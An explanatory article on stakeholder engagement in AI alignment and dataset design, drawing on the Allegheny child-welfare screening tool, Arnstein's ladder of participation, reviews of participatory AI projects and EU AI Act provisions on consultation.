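# Stakeholder Engagement in AI Alignment and Dataset Design

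## What it means to consult people about an AI system

Stakeholder engagement in AI is the practice of asking people outside a development team what an AI system should do and what data it should learn from. Companies do it for chatbots, and public agencies do it for software that helps officials make decisions about benefits, policing or child protection. It can range from a survey to a board on which outsiders hold a veto.

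The Allegheny Family Screening Tool illustrates what people can be consulted about when an AI system is built. Since August 2016, child protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used this statistical model to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. It draws on county records, including jail and juvenile probation files, and gives each family a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the estimated chance that the county will place a child from the family in foster care within two years. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of project documents from the county's Department of Human Services, the researchers and the county chose to predict foster care placement because deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. The county sought input during development, and community stakeholders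 took part in long discussions about whether to include race in the data. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that many of the families may still not know that the tool exists. The auditors calculated that the county's current rule would label 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

Everyone with an interest in such a tool is a stakeholder, including the county that pays for it, the researchers who built it, the screeners who read the scores, and the families. An affected community is a group of stakeholders who bear a system's effects whether or not they use it. Parents in Allegheny County do not operate the screening tool, but they and their children bear most of the consequences. Participatory AI refers to arrangements that let people outside the development team influence decisions about a system.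 Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the values it is meant to have. Researchers use the word mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, but the definition applies to any AI system and does not specify who decides what the system is meant to do.

### How a model acquires its goals and values

The work begins with choosing a problem. Allegheny County asked for proposals in 2014 to make better use of its data, and by mid-2015 it had settled on a tool for use when a child welfare call comes in. It could have used the same records for other purposes. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) consulted 35 parents, caseworkers and others with direct experience of such agencies, some of whom wanted tools that would evaluate the agency and its workers.

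Developers then pick the training data, the examples from which the model learns patterns. The Allegheny team started with more than 800 variables and kept 112, using a statistical cut-off that it described as "rather arbitrary". The ACLU's auditors later retrained a newer version without the juvenile probation records. Its accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. Black children named as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to have such a record. The records added almost no accuracy and affected Black children more, so it is hard to call their inclusion a technical necessity. Dutch tax authorities made a cruder choice when they treated nationality as a risk factor in a model for detecting fraud in childcare benefit claims. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban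 racist algorithms* (2021) puts the number of parents and caregivers falsely accused in the tens of thousands.

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict. In Allegheny County the label is foster placement, which happens when child protection workers remove a child from home. A model trained on it learns what the agency has tended to do, which can differ from what happened to the child. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nonetheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". The county has some evidence for the link, since higher scores went with more hospital visits for injuries, including abusive ones, but somebody still decided that placement was a close enough measure of harm. For images and text, the labels usually come from annotators, people paid to sort or rate examples. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power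 to the People?*, cite ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries filtered and checked. Those workers judged whether a picture fitted a category that others had chosen.

Language models go through further steps. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of answering people. Annotators then look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and their choices make up the preference data. From these a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer *A* a number *r(A)*, such that

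P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal numbers are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 1 means that about 73% of judgments should favor the higher one. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Selecting the annotators and defining "better" in their instructions both involve value choices, for instance when one answer is frank and the other is kind. The formula involves another, because it gives each answer a single number and so roughly averages disagreements between groups of annotators.

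Many developers also write a specification, a document stating how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. They can use it to instruct annotators, write training examples or have another model grade answers. When writing it, they have to decide, among other things, how far the model should defer to a business that deploys it when the user wants something different.

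Even evaluation depends on what someone chooses to count. The ACLU's auditors describe an imaginary family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, but the county's rule uses the highest score, so the whole household counts as high risk. The developers had generally reported accuracy for each child. When the auditors measured it by household, which is how the hotline uses the scores, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false alarms and wider racial gaps.

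The last stage is deployment, when someone decides what a score or an answer will lead to. In Allegheny County, a score of 18 or more on a report that includes a child under 16 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. By 2019, staff were following that default in only about 61% of cases. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded middling scores and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. A consultation only about the model can therefore miss much of what decides a family's case.

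*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and concludes that most projects involve people in only one phase, while experts control problem definition, deployment and what follows. It proposes shared decisions at every stage, from "co-framing" to "co-maintenance". *The urban right to AI* (2026) adopts the same scheme and describes co-framing as a phase in which communities do more than react to a ready-made solution and the team records how their views changed the problem statement. The scheme has no track record. It came out of four workshops in Montréal with twenty participants, of whom nine were researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates, so the demand that communities should decide came largely from professionals.

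### Four reasons to ask, and whom each one points to

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the motives for participation into instrumental (consulting people leads to better results) and normative (including them is right in itself). Four more specific reasons recur in the literature. Organizers often cite several at once, which causes problems because a process that satisfies one can be useless for another.

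People who live with a problem know things about it that developers do not. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes a case in Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. In Allegheny County, frontline staff told the modelers that the "victim" field in the records was somewhat arbitrary, and the team scored every child named in a report. The people consulted for this purpose need not be a representative sample. A few with direct experience may be enough if someone asks them early and lets them talk freely. Questionnaires work poorly for this purpose. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers ranked playgrounds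 for toddlers first without knowing that free health insurance might have been an option.

Companies make the more commercial argument that consultation makes products work better. On this view, the people to ask are the users, and the obvious methods are prototypes, trials and ratings, since the developer can measure whether performance improves. The Allegheny screeners, who were users, asked for the current allegation to count toward the score. The designers had deliberately left it out because they thought screeners could weigh it themselves, but they agreed to include it because doing so increased the staff's confidence in the tool. That doesn't establish whether the change was good for the families, who are scored by the tool but don't use it.

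If affected people have a right to a say in an AI system, they have it even when they have no special insight and when consulting them is slow, teaches the developers nothing and does not improve the system. Respecting that right requires methods that give people some power, such as a vote or a veto, and people must be able to refuse the system. Most participants in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues opposed the current risk models. But affected people do not all agree. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses. Children have the most at stake in child protection, but the workshop organizers excluded anyone under 18, which raises the question of who may exercise the right to a say for someone else.

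Legitimacy gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. An elected government may reply that it already has legitimacy. Arnstein reports the same dispute from the 1960s. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils represent the community, and Adam Walinsky answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968. Where elections leave such gaps, a consultation can add legitimacy if it reaches the wider public as well as those directly affected, and has open rules and published reasons. A representative sample suits this purpose but is much less suited to gathering knowledge, since a random thousand adults may include very few who have been through an investigation. Four parents who have been through one could expose a serious flaw in the tool, but nobody chose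 them to represent the county.

Legitimacy is also the reason for consulting people that is most open to abuse, because an organizer can settle for appearing legitimate. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion piece on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that organizers can use a consultation to justify deployment even when the community they consulted has no authority over what happens next.

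### From the Scandinavian shop floor to machine learning

These reasons have different histories. Birhane and colleagues, following the usual account, trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers worked with employees facing new technology at work, with the aim of workplace democracy. One strand, the Collective Resource Approach, taught workers about new machines so that their unions could bargain over how they were introduced. Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, wrote that "we deliberately made the choice of siding with workers and their organisations".

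In the same decades, large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology and changed its purpose. They brought in end users to improve quality and cut time and costs. Customers got better products, but the people who took part did not necessarily benefit and were unlikely to gain any power. Since then, people have used the term "participatory design" both when they argue for participation as a right and when they argue for it as a way to improve products. Participation had also served rulers earlier. Birhane and colleagues recall that British colonial administrators in the 1920s governed through local chiefs and presented this as local involvement.

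AI research largely missed these waves. Early systems ran on hand-written logic, and their developers needed little input from the public. Machine learning required large amounts of human data, so its first mass "participants" were annotators, such as ImageNet's, who had no influence over the purpose of their work. Toward 2020, evidence of harm from algorithms in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring led researchers and campaigners to ask for participation in the older sense. Some groups did not wait to be consulted, and by 2020 a collective of African researchers was building language technology for its own communities. Public consultation has since become routine, and according to the OECD piece, every major AI lab now conducts some form of it.

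### Arnstein's ladder

The standard tool for judging consultations about AI systems is a scale that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a United States federal program for poor urban neighborhoods that required cities to give residents access to decisions. Her scale has eight rungs, illustrated with her own examples and ordered by how much power citizens have over the result.

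| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on committees to win their support | Residents sign for a service center without learning that it will only refer them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to cure the participants | A father whose baby died after a hospital sent them home gets an invitation to child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | Residents in Providence give in to a technical explanation of why the white district gets four of six playgrounds |
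| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | A New Haven meeting votes by show of hands on whether it favors a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, officials decide | A few hand-picked poor residents join a board on which others hold the majority |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions | Philadelphia residents win five of eleven committee seats and a say before plans reach the council |
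| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have the dominant voice | A New Haven neighborhood corporation holds eleven of 21 seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the program | A neighborhood corporation receives its funds with no intermediary |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder nonparticipation and the next three tokenism. People on the tokenistic rungs may speak and even be heard, but they cannot make anyone act on what they say. Without a redistribution of power, she wrote, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Later writers on AI call taking credit for such exercises participation-washing. Arnstein also thought that people with power seldom give it up voluntarily. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them, angry residents had forced the change.

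She acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programs might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out obstacles such as racism among the powerful and weak local organization among the powerless. She also took seriously the objections to citizen control, including its cost and the risk that opportunists take over. In her own Denver example, the planners only consulted residents, which is the fourth rung, but the residents still changed the program. The ladder measures how much power people are guaranteed, which can differ from how much influence they end up having. A developer who wants knowledge or a better product can therefore get it through consultation, but if people have a right to a say, they need at least the sixth rung, because below it the organizers can ignore every answer.

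Most participatory work in AI sits low on the ladder of participation. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed twelve of the authors. Most projects asked people about particular implementation details but did not let them make the main design decisions, often because money and time were short. The discussions in Allegheny County about whether to include race in the model belong on the same part of the ladder. Community stakeholders debated the question at length with staff and researchers, but the county made the decision. It decided that the model could include race if doing so substantively improved the predictions, but race turned out to make little difference.

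## Deciding which decisions are open and how much power to share

Before inviting anyone, an organizer has to establish which decisions about the system are still open and how much power outsiders will have over each. By the time people in Allegheny County discussed the use of race, the county had already requested proposals for using its records. Whether to include one variable is a much smaller question than whether to score families at all, and participants need to know which question they will be discussing.

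### Seven decisions and four degrees of power

In most projects, outsiders could influence at least seven decisions: whether to build the system, what goal to give it, which data to train it on, which label it should predict, where to set the threshold at which a score triggers action, how to deploy it, and when to withdraw it. These decisions tend to close in roughly that order, and the early ones limit the later ones. Once a team has chosen foster placement as its label, a debate about the threshold can change how many families staff investigate, but the score will still predict placement. Signing a contract with a supplier can close several decisions at once, so the list is best drawn up before procurement.

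For each open decision, the organizer can inform people, consult them, share the decision with them or give them a veto. Informing, consulting and sharing correspond to the third, fourth and sixth rungs of Arnstein's ladder. If the organizer only consults people, promising to publish the reasons for its decision makes their input harder to ignore. A veto lets outsiders stop a proposal but not replace it with a better one. For example, a community board that can block deployment but had no part in the design can only accept or reject the tool as designed.

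It therefore matters who draws up the options as well as who picks one. Delgado and colleagues include this in their scale of four modes of participation. When an organizer consults people, they state their preferences, for example by ranking policies. When it includes them, they deliberate about options it has already defined. When it collaborates with them, they help create the options, and when they own the process, they also shape the procedure and decide the outcome. Some researchers call a design process "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate ready-made choices.

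A county planning a new child-protection tool might publish commitments like these, which are an invented example:

| Decision | Who draws up the options | What outsiders can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Agency, parents and caseworkers | Veto | Refusing is hardest once the agency has spent the money |
| Goal | Agency, parents and caseworkers | Share the decision | Some may prefer a tool that evaluates the agency |
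| Data | Developers | Give views, and veto juvenile records | Families know how such records come about |
| Label | Developers and caseworkers | Give views | Caseworkers know what a placement does and does not indicate |
| Threshold | Developers, who show the effects of several settings | Share the decision | It trades missed abuse against needless investigations |
| Deployment | Agency | Give views | The agency has to answer for each case |
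| Withdrawal | Anyone | Force a review | Some faults appear only in use |

Other allocations would be just as defensible. Parents could arguably have a veto in every row, though the agency also has duties toward children, and a veto that protects parents could leave a child in danger. Delgado and colleagues say that their scale does not imply that every project should give stakeholders ownership. They ask organizers to specify how much authority people will have in a given project, because no one can check whether a promise of "participation" alone has been kept.

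Whoever draws up such a list exercises power, since they can leave out the decision that people care about most. An organizer can reduce this problem by making the list the subject of the first meeting. That would be unusual, since none of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed involved people in early discussions of the participatory process or their own role in it.

### What organizers open in practice

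Delgado and colleagues drew the 80 papers in their review from the proceedings of computing and AI conferences, so the results show what academics and company researchers publish. They provide little evidence about public consultations that nobody wrote up for a conference.

All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how a system explains its output. Only eight let them influence the model, which the review defines as the model's type, features, objective or classification threshold. Eight involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. No project let people rule out AI altogether, but this figure partly reflects how the review searched for papers. If a community had talked a research team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system.

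Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once. Three of the 80 projects kept community stakeholders involved throughout.

Delgado and colleagues invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and the 12 who agreed mostly blamed their working conditions. Company researchers had to fit participation to senior managers' targets. Academics needed to publish quickly and could not count on funding for relationships that take years to build. One industry researcher said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and considered that better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree because they think a token exercise can reinforce inequalities within a community or take the place of a more serious process.

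The interviews also show how shared decisions can fail in practice. Many teams put designers or user researchers between the participants and the engineers, partly because they thought participants could not follow the technology. One interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". If engineers never meet the people they are supposed to share a decision with, they can easily make it among themselves without noticing that they have broken a promise.

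A newer collection gives a much more favorable picture. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and codes the stages at which people took part, counting some projects at several stages. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects (65%), in governance in 72 (55%) and in evaluation in 57 (44%). Fewer projects involved people in data collection (37), deployment (33) or design (24), and the fewest involved them in model training (16, or 12%) or model development (nine, or 7%).

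The 65% for problem formulation is much higher than the 10% of papers in the older review that involved people to shape scope and purpose. Most of the gap probably comes from how each collection selected its cases. The atlas includes a project only if public documents show a mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions. It excludes projects that only tested a product on users, whereas Delgado and colleagues accepted any design work that used participatory techniques, including studies confined to the interface. The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects and classes 39 of them as led by communities, so it is unsurprising that communities often helped define the problem. Its stage counts record only where people took part, not how much influence they had, so the 85 could include both a project in which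 residents made one suggestion about the problem and a project in which they chose it.

Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and North America and Europe account for 65 of the 131 projects. Projects with communications staff or a duty to report to funders are easier to find than equally important local ones that left no trace on the web. The atlas gives 25 records the lowest of its three evidence grades and flags 24 as cases for review.

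In both collections, however, roughly one project in ten opened the model itself to outsiders. Because the cases were chosen so differently, this is the most reliable finding in either collection. Much of model-building is too technical for lay people, which may explain the low figure, but this explanation is less convincing for setting thresholds. People can judge how many needless investigations are worth one case of abuse discovered in time without understanding the mathematics, provided that the developers can tell them what each setting would lead to.

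Neither collection has much information about what goes on inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies in which practitioners described their work, mostly in interviews. Studies from before 2022 contain little evidence that companies involved users in making AI products fairer or safer. More of the studies since 2023 describe users testing systems, auditing them or taking part in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies usually involve these users after settling the core features, and often through intermediaries such as user researchers. The users can report faults but have little chance to influence the design.

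The outsiders who appear most often in these studies are users, experts in fields such as medicine, and annotators whom companies hire through other firms. People who are affected by a system but don't use it are not among them. Annotators help build the system, but they often have few ways to object when they think their guidelines are biased. Some teams could not get the expert help they wanted because their budgets were too small or the schedules did not match. Company leaders were often reluctant to show experimental features to outsiders. One proposed remedy is an algorithm review board, modeled on the committees that review research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority.

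Much of this review's evidence of progress comes from practitioners describing their own workplaces, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The review also found few studies of generative AI, so its conclusions may not apply to the laboratories that build the largest language models.

### Models without a definable public

A developer can list the people with a stake in a child-protection tool, even if some of them are hard to reach. No one can do this for a general-purpose model, because its developer sells it for uses that can't all be listed in advance and other businesses build their own products on it. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost any use.

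One review of attempts to involve people covered rating answers, contributing to a model's written rules, red-teaming, and work with particular groups such as artists or maternal health workers. In nearly all of these attempts, the developer kept control of whether to build the model, what other data to train it on and what it could be used for. Contributors had no guarantee that their input would change anything. The few exceptions were exploratory and focused on a single field, such as a plan for African artists to create a dataset of their work that others would have to license.

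Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. The first is control, since companies answer to shareholders, gain little from giving up decisions and expose themselves to criticism when they bring in advocacy groups. The second is universality, since people know their own situations best. A high-school teacher who is asked whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions has to imagine situations in the abstract, but could say a great deal about the risks of a tutoring program in a particular classroom.

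Suresh and colleagues call it "intractable" for affected communities to meaningfully shape a universal model. The argument is more convincing as a description of how little power developers have shared so far than as proof that they couldn't share more. New laws or different owners might change developers' incentives, although Suresh and colleagues reply that even a university or an open-source project would have to coordinate the work centrally. Citizens also vote on constitutions without foreseeing every case to which courts will apply them. The point about knowledge is harder to answer, because an organizer who wants to learn from people's experience will learn less by asking about AI in general than by asking about a tool those people might use next month.

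Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers on top of the foundation, where the developer creates the general model. The middle layer, called the subfloor, covers a whole field such as healthcare or journalism. Nonprofits, unions, local governments or similar bodies would own it and maintain shared datasets, adapted models, audits and rules. The surface layer is a specific product in a particular place.

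Software that records a conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a medical note has to understand many accents and dialects, but a single clinic would struggle to collect enough speech to test this. In the middle layer, patient organizations could pool recordings from several communities, use them to adapt a shared speech model and decide which risks to audit. An organization in a mainly Black community might ask Black midwives which errors would be dangerous in maternity care. A clinic would then start from a model that others had already tested, and its own patients and staff could discuss whether they want the software at all and would keep the right to refuse it.

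The middle layer could also put pressure on the foundation. A single writer is unlikely to change what a developer trains on, but a media workers' union such as the NewsGuild could assemble its members' work and negotiate a license for it. In a third example, about fraud detection in card payments, cardholders would report unfair refusals to working groups attached to an existing industry standards body. These groups would look for patterns and issue guidance to banks.

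All three cases are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They list several weaknesses in their plan. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the developer of the general model, the body that adapted it and the company that released the product could each blame the others. The boundaries between fields are unsettled, and a middle layer as broad as "the English language" would recreate the concentration of power it was meant to correct. Powerful companies could use the plan for participation-washing. The plan would also demand time from people who may have little to spare.

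There are two further problems. First, many people put their medical or legal questions directly to a general chatbot, with no clinic or professional body in between, and for them the foundation and the surface belong to the same company. Second, Deng and colleagues found that businesses that build on a general model may know little about how its developer designed it, while the developer may lack data on how people use the resulting products. An organization in the middle layer might therefore have to bargain for information before it could bargain for anything else.

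The layers are still useful for sorting decisions. A clinic can offer its patients a veto over whether it uses a transcription tool, but it can't offer them a say in the general model's training data and should tell them so. The developer can open up decisions about that data or the model's default behavior. Describing a discussion of one product as a say over the underlying model would be misleading.

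### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mostly does not require organizations to involve stakeholders, although commentators often say it does. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and deciding on public benefits (Annex III).

Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, comes closest. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 27*, it applies to deployers (organizations that use a system) that are public bodies, are private companies providing public services, or use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. They must carry out the assessment before deploying most of the systems in Annex III. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains, its purpose is to identify risks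 to the people likely to be affected and measures to take if those risks materialize. A deployer can do this without speaking to any of them. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, says that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, where appropriate, but recitals help courts to interpret a law and do not create duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this unchanged. It replaced two paragraphs of Article 27. One now lets deployers refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment that data protection law may already require of them, and the other provides for a simplifying questionnaire template. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the assessments but warns that the first change could narrow them to questions of data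 protection. The General Data Protection Regulation, however, goes further than the AI Act on consultation. Its Article 35 requires organizations to seek the views of the people whose data they process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate", which leaves organizations a good deal of room to decide against it.

The main provisions compare as follows:

| Provision | What it says about outsiders | Force |
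|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers must consider whether a high-risk system could harm children or other vulnerable groups | Binding, but no duty to ask them |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work; people must learn that an Annex III system helps to decide about them | Binding duty to inform |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights | Binding, but no duty to consult |
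| AI Act, recital 96 | Deployers could involve affected groups in that assessment | Encouragement |
| AI Act, Article 95 (2024 text) | Voluntary codes of conduct may promote stakeholders' participation in design | Encouragement |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 35 | Organizations must seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate | Binding, with a wide exception |

The Act allows civil society organizations to support the drafting of codes of practice for general-purpose models. This gives them some influence on industry-wide rules, but no say over a particular model.

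Even the existing duties will not apply for some time. EDRi reports that key obligations for many Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objects in its commentary *AI Omnibus* that the EU made substantive changes to the Act without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

Under these two laws, an organization that shares a decision or grants a veto does so by choice and can usually reverse that choice. An agency that wants families to rely on its promise should write it into something that binds the agency, such as a contract with the supplier that makes payment depend on the families' approval. The agency should also record what Mushkani considers the minimum for judging any claim of participation: the stage at which people take part, the groups involved, the decisions they can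 influence, and the mechanism that turns what they say into a decision.

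## Working out who is affected and who can speak for them

An organizer that knows which decisions are open still has to find the people those decisions affect. Suppose that a hospital wants to buy a model for its emergency department. The model gives each arriving patient an urgency score, and nurses use the scores to decide who sees a doctor first. Nurses and patients obviously have a stake in it. To find the others, the hospital can trace the model from its training data through to the jobs and waiting times it changes. The result of this invented exercise might look like this:

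| Relation to the model | In the hospital | Why an organizer may miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Triage nurses and emergency doctors | Managers may answer on their behalf |
| People who get a score | Arriving patients | They are ill when they meet the system and leave soon afterwards |
| People affected by someone else's score | Patients who wait longer because others moved ahead, and their relatives | Nobody connects the delay with the model |
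| People whose data trained it | Former patients, perhaps of another hospital | They may not know that anyone used their records |
| Annotators | Clinicians who rated the urgency of old cases | The supplier hired them |
| People displaced | Staff whose posts or tasks the hospital cuts | They may have left before the consultation starts |
| People who cannot take part | Small children, unconscious patients, some people with dementia | An invitation is no use to them |

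Even this table leaves out people who avoid hospitals, for instance because they fear the bill. The hospital has few records of them, so the model may be least accurate for them when they do arrive. An organizer would have to look for them at places such as free clinics.

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, argue that participatory projects concentrate on primary stakeholders, whom a system clearly and directly affects, and neglect secondary ones. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as volunteers whose writing ends up in training data. Their 12 interviewees included a paid content moderator who had not known that her work was training an AI system. A volunteer forum moderator did know, but she could keep her work out of the training data only by leaving her community. Ajmani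 and colleagues conclude that people need information before they can consent, and that even consent is not enough if they can't shape what happens next. The hospital therefore has to tell former patients about the use of their records before it can ask them anything.

Most contributors probably know less than the people interviewed. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people are likely to be well informed. The volunteer moderator said her colleagues did not think about AI training at all.

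AI research took the word "stakeholder" from management theory, which has a wide and a narrow definition. The wide one covers everyone who can affect an organization's purpose or be affected by it, and the narrow one covers only those whose support the organization needs to exist. Applied to the triage model, the narrow definition includes former patients, because the model could not exist without their records, but it leaves out the man with chest pain who waits an extra hour because of a wrong score. A stakeholder map for a consultation therefore needs the wide definition, even though it has no clear limit. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once an AI system is open to the public.

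### The boundary problem

The moral idea behind a stakeholder map is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Someone must first work out who is affected, which political philosophers call the boundary problem. A vote can't solve it, because the organizers would first need to know who may vote.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), examined what it would mean to give a say to everyone affected by a decision. Including everyone whom the decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who belongs to the group. One might instead include everyone whom any option on the agenda would affect, but somebody has to set the agenda. If the hospital considers only whether to buy the triage model, the people affected are mainly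 its own patients and staff. If it also considers spending the money on a clinic in a distant village, the villagers have a stake too, but they lose it if a manager removes that option before the first meeting. Goodin concluded that a consistent principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. He accepted this as the ideal and treated limiting what a smaller group may do to outsiders, or compensating those outsiders, as second best.

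Other philosophers think that a principle with this result must be wrong or incomplete. Robert Nozick had objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when four men propose to the same woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), David Miller responded to arguments like Goodin's by saying that democracy also needs a group whose members trust one another enough to deliberate, and that a worldwide electorate would lack this trust. The all-subjected principle, a rival view, gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. It would include the patients in the queue, who have to accept their place, but probably not the former patients whose records were used to train the model.

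A hospital still has to decide how much weight to give a nurse's view against a patient's. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. This version is the most useful for an organizer because people's shares of power can differ from one decision to the next. Nurses have a lot at stake in how the score appears on their screens, and former patients in whether a supplier may keep their records. But whoever measures the stakes can skew the result. In Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023), the legal scholar Michele Gilman describes public participation as giving influence to the people "most likely to be affected". That is practical, but a person's stake also depends on how badly they could be affected. A patient with a rare disease that the model doesn't recognize is unlikely to turn up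 on any given day, but one who does could die.

*Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on written principles for AI models, also notes that whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value judgments that nobody has democratically authorized, including who takes part. No procedure removes this problem entirely, but an organizer can at least publish its map with reasons, invite people to say whom it has left out, and let someone outside the project team rule on their requests.

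### What developers mean by "the public"

A stakeholder map for a general-purpose chatbot would never be finished, and developers tend to say they will ask "the public". *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an account of a two-day workshop Dai ran at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that people who use this phrase mean different groups.

Some people use "stakeholders" to mean users. Dai analyzed posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which she thinks fairly represented ChatGPT's users and their concerns during the period she studied. Records of real use show what people do with a system when no researcher is directing them. They don't show why people used it or what happened to them afterwards, and they leave out people the system affects who don't use it.

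Others mean participants in studies and polls. Researchers can choose exactly what to ask these people, but the setting is less natural, and the result depends on who signs up. The two publics can differ enough to reverse the answer, so a company that consults only its users could wrongly report that the public approves of AI. One speaker at the workshop presented poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

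Dai's remaining candidate is anyone who wants to report a problem. Because these people come forward themselves, they can raise subjects no researcher had thought of. Their reports are good evidence that a fault exists but poor evidence of how common it is. The reports also depend on people noticing the fault. A patient who waits too long in the emergency department sees a crowded room and may not know that others were put first because of a score.

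An organizer can consult all of these groups for different purposes, as long as it says which one it asked. The hospital might collect reports to find errors and also poll residents on whether they accept automated triage at all, since error reports don't settle whether anyone should use the system. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public red-teaming of generative AI, makes a similar distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback.

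### Resembling a group and answering to it

Most consultations have room for only a few people from each group on the map, so the organizer has to know in what sense they represent the rest. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. A descriptive representative resembles the people represented, for example in age or illness. A substantive representative acts in their interests. A formal representative is someone the group authorizes to act for it beforehand or can hold to account afterwards. One person can have any of these qualities without the others. For example, a patient whom the hospital picks from its files resembles other patients, but the others did not choose that person and can't remove them.

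Jane Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) defends, under certain conditions, choosing representatives who resemble the group they speak for. Resemblance helps most when a group has good reason to distrust the institution, since people talk more openly to someone who shares their experience. It also helps when the group has not yet formed clear views on a question, because representatives must then rely on their own experience. Both conditions often hold for AI. Hardly any patient group, for example, has a settled position on urgency scores. But Mansbridge warned that choosing people by resemblance can suggest that all members of a group think alike, and that members may be less critical of a representative who looks like them.

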